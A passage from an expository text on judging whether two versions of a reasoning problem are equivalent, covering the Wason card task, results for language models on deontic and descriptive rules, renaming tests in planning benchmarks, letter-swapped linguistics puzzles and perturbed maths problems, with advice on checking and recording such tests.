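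A test based on isomorphs needs informational equivalence, because otherwise a solver may fail one version for lack of a fact. Such a test rarely has computational equivalence and doesn't strictly need it, but without it, the tester has to allow for the extra work one version may require when interpreting a difference in scores.

### The card selection task

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether two versions of a short puzzle are equivalent. Peter Wason introduced the puzzle in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a number on one side and a letter on the other. The visible sides are 7, 8, D and d. The rule is that a card with an odd number on one side has a capital letter on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

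The answer is 7 and d. Most people choose 7 but not d, and many choose D, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. Fewer than 10% of people choose the right pair, according to *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026). *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got less than half of such problems right.

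In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar, where anyone drinking beer had to be over a certain age. The science magazine Nautilus reports that 75% of people solved the problem. *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) uses a similar problem with a minimum age of 20, and its four cards correspond to Wason's.

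| Number and letter | Drinking age | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Drinking beer | Yes. The other side could break the rule. |
| 8 | Drinking cola | No. The rule doesn't apply. |
| D | 25 years old | No. Nothing on the other side could break the rule. |
| d | 16 years old | Yes. The other side could break the rule. |

Both rules have the form "if p, then q", and the answer in both is the p card and the not-q card. If we count the versions as isomorphs, the difference between under 10% and 75% is a very large effect of presentation.

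Familiar content doesn't always help. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes a 1972 experiment in which British participants reasoned well about a postage rule for sealed and unsealed envelopes. At the time, unsealed mail was cheaper to send. Griggs and Cox failed to get the same result with Americans, which suggests that the British participants were drawing on their experience with such rules.

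### Two explanations of the difference

In 1985, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people reason about rules like the drinking age with "pragmatic reasoning schemas". *Evoking the Permission Schema* (Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak, 1993) describes these schemas as less general than the rules of logic but more general than memories of specific cases. One of them, the permission schema, applies whenever someone must meet a precondition before taking an action. In the drinking rule, the action is drinking and the precondition is being old enough (Psychology in Action).

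Someone who applies the schema checks the beer drinker, who is required to have met the precondition, and the 16-year-old, who hasn't met it and so isn't allowed to drink beer. The schema doesn't require checking the other two people. A 7 or a capital D doesn't suggest permission, so Wason's version doesn't call the schema to mind.

Cheng and Holyoak also tried a permission rule with no familiar subject matter, and more people solved the task with it than with a comparable rule that wasn't about permission, so the theory doesn't depend on experience with bars. Holyoak and Cheng (1995), in *Pragmatic Reasoning With a Point of View*, report that nine-year-olds can also solve the full task when the rule is about what someone may or must do.

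Leda Cosmides offered a narrower, evolutionary explanation: natural selection gave people specialised mental procedures for social exchange, or cooperation for mutual benefit. She argued that exchange is worthwhile only if people can detect cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its requirement. In the bar, the cheat is the underage drinker, and finding one happens to require turning over the same cards as formal logic does. Cosmides designed eight tests to separate her theory from its rivals, and reported that all eight supported it. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task*, a 1993 paper covering four experiments with 760 people, replicated her basic finding that social contract versions of the task are easier.

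Cheng and Holyoak (1989) replied that Cosmides had described their theory too narrowly. They had proposed schemas for obligations and causes as well as permissions. In an obligation, a situation such as a child falling ill requires a person to act.

Both theories predict that people will choose the correct cards for the drinking rule, and so does the theory that people apply formal logic. *Pragmatic Schemas and the Selection Task* notes that the rules in the permission schema give the same answers as logic. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which procedure produced it, and people who get the drinking version right may have no general ability to apply "if p, then q".

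In one experiment, participants saw a rule that made pensions depend on length of service, and took the part of either the employer or an employee. Almost all the employers chose the cards that logic requires, those for people who might have a pension they hadn't earned. Most employees chose the other two cards, those for people who might have earned a pension and not received it. Everyone saw the same rule and cards, but the employees were looking for a different violation. Changing the solver's role may therefore change the problem, even when the rule stays the same.

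### Whether the two versions ask for the same thing

In a reply to their critics, Holyoak and Cheng (1995) call the versions about regulations "isomorphs" of Wason's task. Ken Manktelow and David Over, and later Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen, disagreed, arguing that people in the bar are looking for rule-breakers, while people with the number cards are testing whether a rule is true. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the law without making it false, whereas an odd number with a small letter behind it makes Wason's rule false.

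The formal definition helps show why this matters. Suppose you turn the cards over one at a time. If you turn over the 7 and find a small letter, the rule is false, so you have reached the goal and can stop. In the bar, if you check the beer drinker and find that he is 15, you still have to check the 16-year-old, who may be another offender. The same move leads to the goal in only one of the problems, so the two problem spaces don't match.

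Wason's instructions avoid this difference because the solver has to choose all the cards before turning any over. The same two cards are then correct in both versions. But people may not read the instructions so strictly. They may think about what they would do after seeing the first card. They may also wonder whether the rule covers more than these four cards, in which case no choice of cards could prove it true. Questions like these don't arise in the bar version, because each person there either breaks the law or doesn't.

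The objection applies to some experiments more than others. In Cosmides's abstract version, a clerk has to check whether students' documents have the right codes, and the question is whether any of them violate the rule. The question is the same in her drinking version, so the two differ less than Wason's puzzle and the bar problem do.

The best way to separate the effects is to vary the rule and the question independently. In *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance on Wason's Selection*, Noveck and O'Brien (1996) combined permissions, obligations and neutral rules with two tasks, reasoning from a rule taken as given and reasoning about a rule that is itself in question. They also varied the amount of extra detail, because Cheng and Holyoak's abstract permission problem had more than Wason's original.

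The objection seems partly right, because the drop from 75% to under 10% combines a change of content with a change of task and so doesn't measure the effect of presentation alone. But the objection doesn't show that content has no effect.

### The card task in language models

Lampinen and colleagues released their study in 2022 and later added human participants and newer models. They wrote new problems because the classic ones appear in many articles and courses that models may have seen in training. Some problems had realistic rules, such as requiring passengers who leave the US to have shown a passport. Others had arbitrary rules, such as linking plural words to positive emotions, and a third set used nonsense words.

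Both people and models had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People did no better than that overall. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, but only with realistic rules. All five models were more accurate with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although for two of them the difference was only marginally significant. The models answered at once, without the long working that later became common, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

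Rewording a problem can remove a step, as happened with the nonsense rules. With the arbitrary rule, a solver who sees a card reading "shoes" has to recognise that the word is plural. A nonsense rule links having "more bem" to having "less stope", and the cards state whether there is more or less of each. Some models did better with nonsense rules than with arbitrary ones. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the nonsense wording changes the inferences a solver has to make, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meaning.

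In March 2026, Abe and colleagues published a test of nine open models on 160 problems. Half the problems had descriptive rules, such as one linking multiples of 3 to musical instruments. The other half had deontic rules, about what someone must or must not do, such as "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door." The researchers left out rules that merely allow something. If the rule is that visitors may enter when a lamp is on, nobody can break it by staying outside, so there is no card to turn over. The drinking rule can be broken because it contains a "must", although psychologists call it a permission rule.

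A model had to choose all the correct cards and no others. The table gives the percentage of problems each model got right when it received no worked examples.

| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |
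| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 28.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Every model did better with deontic rules, by between 5 and 45 percentage points. The same was true when the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step working. The gpt-oss and Qwen models, which write reasoning tokens before they answer, still did at least 25 points better with deontic rules.

This looks like the human pattern, but the rules are not matched pairs. One set is about guards, visitors and lawyers, and the other is about numbers, letters and symbols. The descriptive problems may also need extra steps, such as working out whether 9 is a multiple of 3. The difference in scores could come from the word "must", the everyday subject matter, those extra steps, or a combination.

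The wording may also matter. The paper's example prompt lists four cards (a spiral, a triangle, red and green) and asks which to turn over "to verify if the following rule holds true". The rule is that a spiral has a primary colour on the opposite side, and the official answer is the spiral and green. But the prompt doesn't say that every card has a symbol on one side and a colour on the other. A triangle with a spiral on its back would break the rule, so a careful solver might turn over the triangle as well.

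The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, chose the card in the triangle's position 40% of the time on the 20 descriptive rules without a "not", and made almost no other mistakes. It never chose that card on the deontic problems, where the story makes the missing fact obvious. Nobody expects to find "sunny" on the back of a card that reads "rainy", for example. The missing sentence can't explain all the errors, and something else may have led the model to choose that card. But the omission could account for part of the 30-point difference, in which case some of the answers marked wrong were reasonable.

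The deontic set contains a better-matched comparison. The researchers wrote 20 basic rules and made three more versions of each by adding "not" to one or both halves. For example, one rule says that if the lamp is on, the visitor must enter the room, and another says that if the lamp is on, the visitor must not enter it. The two rules are isomorphs, with "entering" and "not entering" exchanged. The card that can reveal a violation is "not entering" for the first rule and "entering" for the second.

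Llama 3.3 70B chose the offending card every time when the second half of the rule contained "not", and 47.5% of the time when it didn't. In the version with "not", the offending card repeats the rule's words. Psychologists call the habit of choosing such cards matching bias, and Abe and colleagues conclude that it explains the models' errors better than a search for confirming cases does. The three models with the highest deontic scores chose the offending card every time in both versions.

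To measure the effect of "must" on its own, a tester could write "if the lamp is on, the visitor enters the room" and "if the lamp is on, the visitor must enter the room", with the same four cards and the same statement about what is on each side. For each rule, half the prompts would ask whether the rule is true and half would ask whether anyone has broken it. The four combinations would show how much the model's answers depend on the rule's wording and how much on the question, although asking whether an obligation is true is odd, because people can disobey a valid rule.

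### Checking that two versions are equivalent

One way to keep versions equivalent is to generate them from a single specification. A program stores the states, moves, start and goal, then fills in a template for each version. This prevents copying mistakes, such as a different number in one version, but not mistakes in the templates. If the template for the courier's problem left out the words "one way", every problem made from it would have the wrong structure, even with a correct specification. A story can also add knowledge that isn't in the specification, as the document story does.

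A program can also check a proposed match directly. Brancaccio and Stefanutti give an algorithm that takes two problem spaces and a pair of functions between them, and tests whether the functions form a homomorphism. It only needs to examine single moves, because longer sequences are built from them. The courier's map has nine legal moves, counting each direction of a two-way street separately. The two-way map has ten, and the move from the park to the museum has no legal counterpart on the original map. For the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, the program would check 78 legal moves. Larger problems can have too many states to check this way in practice.

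When a solver can handle the problem, a tester can run it on both versions and compare the answers. A difference usually means something is wrong with one of the versions or with the solver. Agreement is weaker evidence, because different problems can have the same answer, as dividing 9 by 3 and the courier's problem do. The tester can make the check stricter by comparing every solution, the length of the shortest one, and the answers after a small change to both versions, such as closing the same street.

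Solvers and matching algorithms can miss errors in the words or picture given to the model being tested, because they work on a formal record of the problem. By Simon's definition, two representations are informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other. A tester can therefore give each version to someone who hasn't seen the specification, ask them to write down the states, moves and goal, and compare the result with the specification. A language model could do this more cheaply, but it might fill in a missing rule from memory, particularly for a famous puzzle, and the tester would then miss the omission.

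When no formal specification exists, as with many questions in science, independent judges can decide whether two versions pose the same problem. They can notice differences of meaning that a solver would miss. But judges who share an assumption will make the same mistake. Psychologists who accepted Cheng and Holyoak's account might all agree that the drinking and number problems were isomorphs, while critics of the account might all agree that they weren't. Several copies of one language model are even less independent. Judges should therefore give reasons for their decisions, and the tester should include some pairs that are deliberately unequal to measure how often the judges notice the difference.

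Lampinen and colleagues asked people to rate how believable their rules were on a scale from 0 to 100, and the realistic rules scored much higher than the others. These ratings confirmed that the researchers had changed believability as intended, but couldn't confirm that everything else had stayed the same.

Finally, people can audit the finished problems by trying to solve them in the exact form the model will receive. Abe and colleagues used a language model to fill in their templates, then checked the results by hand and substantially adjusted them. An audit can find ambiguous wording that a solver would miss. In their problem about the guard, the card for not unlocking the door reads "Guard leaving", although a guard could unlock a door and then leave. But auditors who know the intended answer may read it into the problem, so it is better for them to work without the answer key.

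Audits also miss rare mistakes. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs and 20 of them are faulty. An auditor who checks 50 pairs at random has about a 36% chance of picking none of the faulty ones. Even 20 faulty pairs can distort the result. If a model gets exactly one version right in 50 of the 1,000 pairs, as many as 20 of those 50 could be faulty.

The tester should therefore also audit every pair in which the model got only one version right. This removes false evidence of inconsistency, but it misses faulty pairs in which the model happened to get both versions right or both wrong. The tester still needs the random sample to find those, and should apply the same standard to it as to the mismatched pairs.

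## Replacing meaningful names with arbitrary ones

The simplest way to make an isomorph is to keep every rule of a problem and change every name. Researchers call this obfuscation. If each old name gets its own new name, every state and move in the old problem has exactly one counterpart in the new one. This avoids the kind of argument psychologists had over whether versions of the card selection task were equivalent.

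Many experiments with obfuscation use planning problems, in which the solver must find a sequence of actions, called a plan, that leads from a starting state to a goal. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the relations that can hold between objects and the actions that change those relations, and a task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

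In a well-known domain called Blocksworld, a robot rearranges blocks into given stacks. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, or take one off another. Here is the stacking action in PDDL:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))
               (clear ?x) (handempty) (on ?x ?y)))
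```

The robot can stack block x on block y if it is holding x and nothing is on top of y. Afterwards it is no longer holding x, its hand is empty, x is on y, and x is clear but y isn't. Here is the same action with new names:

```
(:action act3
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (pred2 ?x) (pred5 ?y))
  :effect (and (not (pred2 ?x)) (not (pred5 ?y))
               (pred5 ?x) (pred1) (pred7 ?x ?y)))
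```

Words such as "and" and "precondition" belong to PDDL itself, so they stay the same. In the task file, the goal of having block a on block b changes from `(on a b)` to `(pred7 obj1 obj2)`.

A conventional planning program uses names only as labels. It checks whether the current state contains the facts that an action requires, adds and removes facts, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It doesn't use the English meaning of "holding", so changing that name to "pred2" removes nothing it needs. *GADAR* (2026) describes a learned planner that converts each task into a graph, and an automatic test that confirms a task and its renamed version produce identical graphs. Such a test is useful because a planner that breaks ties alphabetically could search in a different order after renaming.

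Conventional planners make a good control. If a planner solves the original and renamed versions equally well, renaming hasn't made the task impossible or lengthened the search. If a language model still scores consistently lower on the renamed version, the drop must come from how it handles the names.

A model can use meaningful names to guess what the rules say. Obadinma and Zhu (2026) give an example in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*: in ordinary language, picking up an object usually leads to holding it. A model that has learned this pattern may not need to check the rules to know what picking up a block does. With arbitrary names, it has to work everything out from the rules.

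### Mystery Blocksworld

The best-known test of this kind is Mystery Blocksworld, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues included in PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. It has the same rules as Blocksworld, but its actions have names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome" (*AlgoPilot*, 2026). These are English words whose meanings have nothing to do with blocks.

Models released between 2022 and 2024 largely failed on renamed planning problems, even though the problems were small. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

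*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, on 300 puzzles in each form, with instructions to show step-by-step working. The model solved 92% of the ordinary puzzles but only 18% of the renamed ones, although it wrote about seven times as much working for the latter. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to write long reasoning before answering, did well on both forms, but its successful solutions to the renamed puzzles typically took 15,000 to 20,000 reasoning tokens, far more than the ordinary puzzles required.

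Earlier models' failures supported the view that language models could not plan and only repeated familiar patterns. QwQ-32B's results suggest that those models failed at least partly because they had no room to work out what the new names meant.

### A larger test with random names

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp made the most thorough comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), and updated it in 2026 with newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total, so that models couldn't have seen the tasks in training. Many were very large. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some needed more than 1,000 steps.

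The researchers then made a second version of every task, replacing the names of all actions, relations and objects with random strings. Each model had one attempt at each version, without tools. The prompt contained the domain and task files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. A valid plan of any length counted as a solution, and a program called VAL checked every plan step by step.

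| Solver | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |

The planner Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the tracks at the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the study, solved slightly more tasks than the planner when the tasks used the original names and slightly fewer when the names were random. So most of Gemini's success didn't depend on familiar names. Familiar names did account for most of GPT-4.1's success, at least on tasks this large.

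A model's score on the original tasks doesn't predict how many it will lose when the names are replaced. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same number of original tasks, but DeepSeek-R1 lost 64 of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 19.

The results by domain are less consistent. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45, first with the original names and then with random ones.

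| Domain | What the plan must do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Did Gemini 3.1 Pro recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | Yes |
| Childsnack | Serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | No |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | Yes |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | No |
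| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | No |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | Yes |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | No |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | Yes |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with the original ones, Gemini 3 Pro solved four more in Blocksworld, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in Spanner. The simpler explanation for these gains is that scores vary from run to run, and each model attempted each task only once. It's also possible that familiar names sometimes lead a model to a poor strategy. A second run with the same names might have changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by several tasks, so its total loss of 14 is hard to interpret. GPT-5's loss of 53 is much harder to attribute to chance, because its score fell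 in all eight domains.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote substantially more reasoning tokens when the names were random. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may have caused some of its failures. The loss of 14 tasks understates the effect of renaming, because the model used more reasoning to get almost the same result.

The researchers could read the Gemini models' reasoning and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a domain despite the new names. For example, it might notice that a task involved pushing things around a grid and conclude that it was Sokoban. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never the others. Recognition could have helped by reminding the model of a known strategy. But the model lost a similar share of tasks in the domains it recognised (7 of 104) and in those it didn't (7 of 141), so its success can't have depended entirely on recognition.

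### Which new names cause the most trouble

The replacements discussed so far were misleading English words and random strings. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, compared several kinds of replacement on the same problems. General game playing is a branch of AI in which a program receives the rules of a game, written in a formal language broadly similar to PDDL, only when it is about to play.

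The researchers selected 35 games, including chess, checkers and Connect Four. They gave models the rules and a sequence of five moves, and asked them to write out only the exact position that followed. Models didn't have to choose good moves, so the task tested applying rules rather than strategy. A simulator checked the answers.

The researchers replaced names in three ways. A "cell" on the board became "term12" in the first version, "openvessel" in the second and "AoinIj6" in the third. The table gives the average percentage of positions that each model got exactly right.

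| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Dictionary words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Świechowski and colleagues describe the loss of performance as "mild". That description fits Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, where the difference wasn't statistically significant across the 35 games, but not the weaker models. GPT-OSS 120B lost four-fifths of its correct answers with random strings and nearly all of them with dictionary words. The differences for Llama 3.3 70B weren't statistically significant, but its score had little room to fall, because even with the original names it got any positions right in only eight games.

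The choice of measure may partly explain why the effect was described as "mild". The researchers also gave partial credit, dividing the number of facts that appeared in both the model's answer and the correct one by the number that appeared in either. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with random strings (0.898) than with the original names (0.865). Its answers with random strings were closer to correct on average but less often completely correct. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 0.688 to 0.345, and its decline wasn't mild by either measure.

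Every model got the lowest percentage of positions correct with dictionary words, and all but Llama did significantly worse with them than with random strings. The researchers attribute this to the words' ordinary meanings, which can conflict with the rules. For example, "openvessel" might suggest an empty cell, but the rules use it for occupied cells too. A model has to keep ignoring such associations, and a random string like "AoinIj6" has few of them.

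*EvoPlan* (2026), a study of a robot planning system that uses a language model, found a similar pattern in Blocksworld. When the system used Qwen3-32B, misleading English words were harder than gibberish and made the model's reasoning longer. However, words and random strings can also differ in ways unrelated to meaning, such as length. In the game study, the random strings had five to eight characters, while some of the invented compounds were much longer.

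Świechowski and colleagues also suggest that random strings are better than numbered placeholders, because names like "term12" and "term14" are easy to confuse. Their evidence is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random strings, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B did marginally better with placeholders, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Renaming lowered scores more on longer problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 9 percentage points lower with numbered placeholders than with the original names after one move, and 18 points lower after ten. A tester who tried only very short problems could therefore underestimate how much a model relies on names.

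Meaningful names can also cause mistakes. In a game called "farmers", no rule makes players lose their old goods when they buy a different kind, although common sense suggests that they should. Models applied this missing rule and gave wrong positions. Renaming should make this mistake less likely, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30% of positions in that game right with the original names and 35% with random strings, a difference too small to show that renaming helped.

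### Searching for the worst possible names

In a study published in November 2026, Obadinma and Zhu trained a small language model, Symbolic-Swapper, to find names that would make other models fail, rather than choosing names at random.

The researchers first trained Symbolic-Swapper on sets of random words that had already caused many failures. It then proposed several new sets of names for a domain, and a program put each set into a planning task for a target model. Symbolic-Swapper received a high reward if the target's plan failed. The reward was slightly higher if the new names were far in meaning from the originals, and lower if Symbolic-Swapper made formatting mistakes. A second language model sometimes read the target's reasoning and suggested how to exploit its difficulties.

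The resulting names reduced planning success by over 70%, even on fairly easy tasks and with planning methods designed to be robust. They also reduced success for models with different architectures. The target models appeared to understand the renamed domains to some extent, but they reasoned less well and corrected fewer of their own mistakes.

Symbolic-Swapper's names were chosen to make the model fail, so they test its worst case, while Corrêa and colleagues' random strings test how it performs when names give it no help. Any name without a space was allowed, so some may have disrupted the models in ways that had little to do with meaning. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that does only slightly worse with random strings can handle any names.

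### Renaming a little at a time

A tester can also vary how many names they replace. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) did this in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* to separate the difficulty of a planning task's structure from the difficulty of understanding its names.

They measured structural difficulty by the number of steps in the shortest plan. They found that an old planning technique estimates this number well without solving the task. It calculates how early each unmet goal could come true if actions never undid anything, then adds up the results. In three domains, ranking tasks by this estimate had an average correlation of 0.93 with ranking them by the length of the shortest plan. Renaming changes neither that length nor the estimate, so neither could explain a difference between two namings of the same task.

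The researchers gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, 40 Blocksworld tasks in five versions. It solved 27 (67.5%) with the original names, 25 with a quarter of the names of relations and actions replaced, 19 with half replaced, 15 with three-quarters replaced and 16 (40%) with all of them replaced. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more actions that were badly formed or broke the rules.

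With only 40 tasks, the small differences between neighbouring versions mean little. The difference between the first and last versions is more convincing, but it comes from one model in one domain. The grader also rejected any action whose name wasn't in the renamed domain, so a model that understood the task but went back to using the old names would have failed.

In another experiment, the same model solved 30% of a set of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35% of a set of renamed ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the first result. The model's success rate with ordinary names was 67.5% in the first experiment and 30% in this one, which suggests that the choice of tasks may have mattered more than the names. Testing a model on the same tasks with both kinds of names avoids this problem.

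### Changing the letters of a language

Obfuscation can also be used outside planning. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives some phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The solver has to work out the grammar and then translate new phrases. A model that already knows the language can translate them without this reasoning.

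The researchers made this harder by swapping letters throughout each puzzle. They couldn't swap them arbitrarily, because spelling sometimes reveals the rule the solver has to find. In one puzzle, the Turkish suffix meaning "without" is "-siz" when the last vowel before it is e or i, and "-suz" when it is o or u. Speakers make e and i with unrounded lips and the tongue further forward, and o and u with rounded lips and the tongue further back, so a solver can see why each pair of vowels takes the same form of the suffix.

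If we swap only e and o, then "-siz" follows o or i and "-suz" follows e or u, so the pattern no longer makes sense. If we also swap i and u, the pairs stay together and the rule still holds. Khouja and colleagues wrote a set of permitted swaps for each puzzle by hand. They also removed language and place names that might identify the language, but kept borrowed words that a solver might need. Two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists audited a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved the puzzles.

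Each puzzle had up to six altered versions, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the official one. The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles. GPT-5 had the highest score on the altered versions, at 0.48.

Part of this loss may come from the strange spelling rather than from losing a shortcut. The researchers gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people, randomly assigning each person an original or an altered version. People scored 5.7 percentage points lower on the altered versions, and models trained to reason at length scored 5.8 points lower on the same six puzzles. So on easier puzzles, the lower scores aren't good evidence that these models had been relying on their knowledge of the languages.

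Three other results are better evidence that models used such knowledge on at least some puzzles. First, when the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o still got about 7% of the original questions right, compared with about 1% of the altered ones, excluding answers that were easy to guess. In one case it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, which required already knowing some Welsh. Second, scores fell very sharply for some widely documented languages, by an average of 0.59 on a Japanese puzzle and 0.57 on an Italian one. Third, scores fell by a similar amount on five puzzles from 2025 that nobody had yet published online, so models can't simply have memorised the solutions.

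To test whether the new spellings were hard for models to divide into tokens, the researchers also made Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, read the text one character at a time. This didn't help, but the model scored below 10% in every condition, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

GPT-5's score fell to 0.29 when the researchers counted only its worst result among the versions of each puzzle. Its success therefore varied from version to version, but the worst of several results tends to be low even if the variation is due to chance.

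Newer models are much better at linguistics puzzles in their original spelling. *The IOL-AI Challenge* tested models on unseen problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned a jury score equivalent to a gold medal. The problems kept their original spelling, so the result doesn't measure how much such a model's score would drop if the letters were changed.

### How to choose names and what to record

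The right names depend on what the tester wants to know. Random strings are a good choice for testing whether a model can solve a problem without help from familiar words. They should all be about the same length, and different enough that the model won't confuse them. To test whether a model can ignore misleading words, the tester should use real words with the wrong meanings, such as "attack" and "overcome". Those results should be reported separately, because a model that fails with misleading names might still succeed with meaningless ones.

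A single set of new names may happen to be unusually easy or hard, so the tester needs to make several for each problem, as Khouja and colleagues did with their letter swaps. It also helps to include a version with different but equally meaningful names, such as "place" instead of "stack". If a model does well on that version but badly with random strings, the loss of meaning is a more likely cause of the drop than the change of wording.

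The tester should also run the original version more than once. The variation between those runs shows how large a difference between namings could arise by chance. In Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, repeated runs would have helped to show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain on the Transport tasks was more than chance variation.

The original names can remain in places that are easy to overlook. The prompt that Corrêa and colleagues used includes the domain's name in both the instructions and the PDDL files, so anyone who reuses it has to change both. File names, comments and worked examples can also reveal the original domain. A program should make the replacements, check that no two names have become the same, and leave the formal language's keywords unchanged. Before testing a model, the tester can translate a known solution into the new names and confirm that the checker accepts it.

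Changing the names leaves the form of the description intact, so a model may still recognise a famous problem. To prevent this, a tester can change more than the names, for example by recasting Blocksworld as a problem about graphs. Developers can also build renaming into an automatic grader to catch answers that work only with particular names.

For each attempt, the tester should save:

- the list of old and new names, so that anyone can translate the answer back
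- the model's exact version and settings
- the full prompt and answer, and their lengths in tokens
- the number of reasoning tokens, and whether the model reached its limit
- whether any visible reasoning mentions the original problem by name
- the first error in a failed answer, such as an unknown name, a badly formed action, an action that the rules forbid or an unmet goal

The type of error can help explain a lower score. If most failed plans contain misspelled names but are otherwise correct, the model probably had trouble copying the strings. If the names are right but the actions break the rules, it probably lost track of what the names stood for or of the current state. A model that stopped at its token limit might have succeeded with more tokens, so the tester can raise the limit for both versions and run them again.

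## Changing the wording, the notation or the subject matter

Renaming changes the labels in a problem but leaves its sentences, rules and layout intact. A tester can go further by rewording the problem, writing it in a different notation or moving it to a different subject. If a model still solves it, the evidence of general competence is stronger, because the model has fewer features of the original to rely on as shortcuts. But these changes are more likely to alter the problem by accident, as has happened in some published tests.

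### New numbers and extra sentences

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths questions into templates so that a program can fill in new names and numbers. For example, a question might ask how many rolls a baker makes in a day if she makes 24 in the morning and 18 in the afternoon. A template could change this to a potter who makes 31 bowls in the morning and 16 in the afternoon. Both questions require addition, but the second is easier because it involves no carrying, so the two aren't strictly isomorphs.

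The researchers also added clauses that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, the baker's problem might add that six of the afternoon rolls are smaller than the others. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), one such clause could cut a model's accuracy by up to 65%.

The baker still makes 42 rolls, but the solver now has to decide whether their size affects the answer. Almost every number in a school problem is needed, so using all of them is a shortcut that normally works. The extra clause exposes models that rely on this shortcut, although it tests their ability to judge relevance rather than to add.

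Those results describe models from 2024, but the problem persists. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) tested open models on isomorphic variants of two older sets of maths problems. Every model, including those trained to reason at length, was substantially less accurate on the variants.

### Scrambled text

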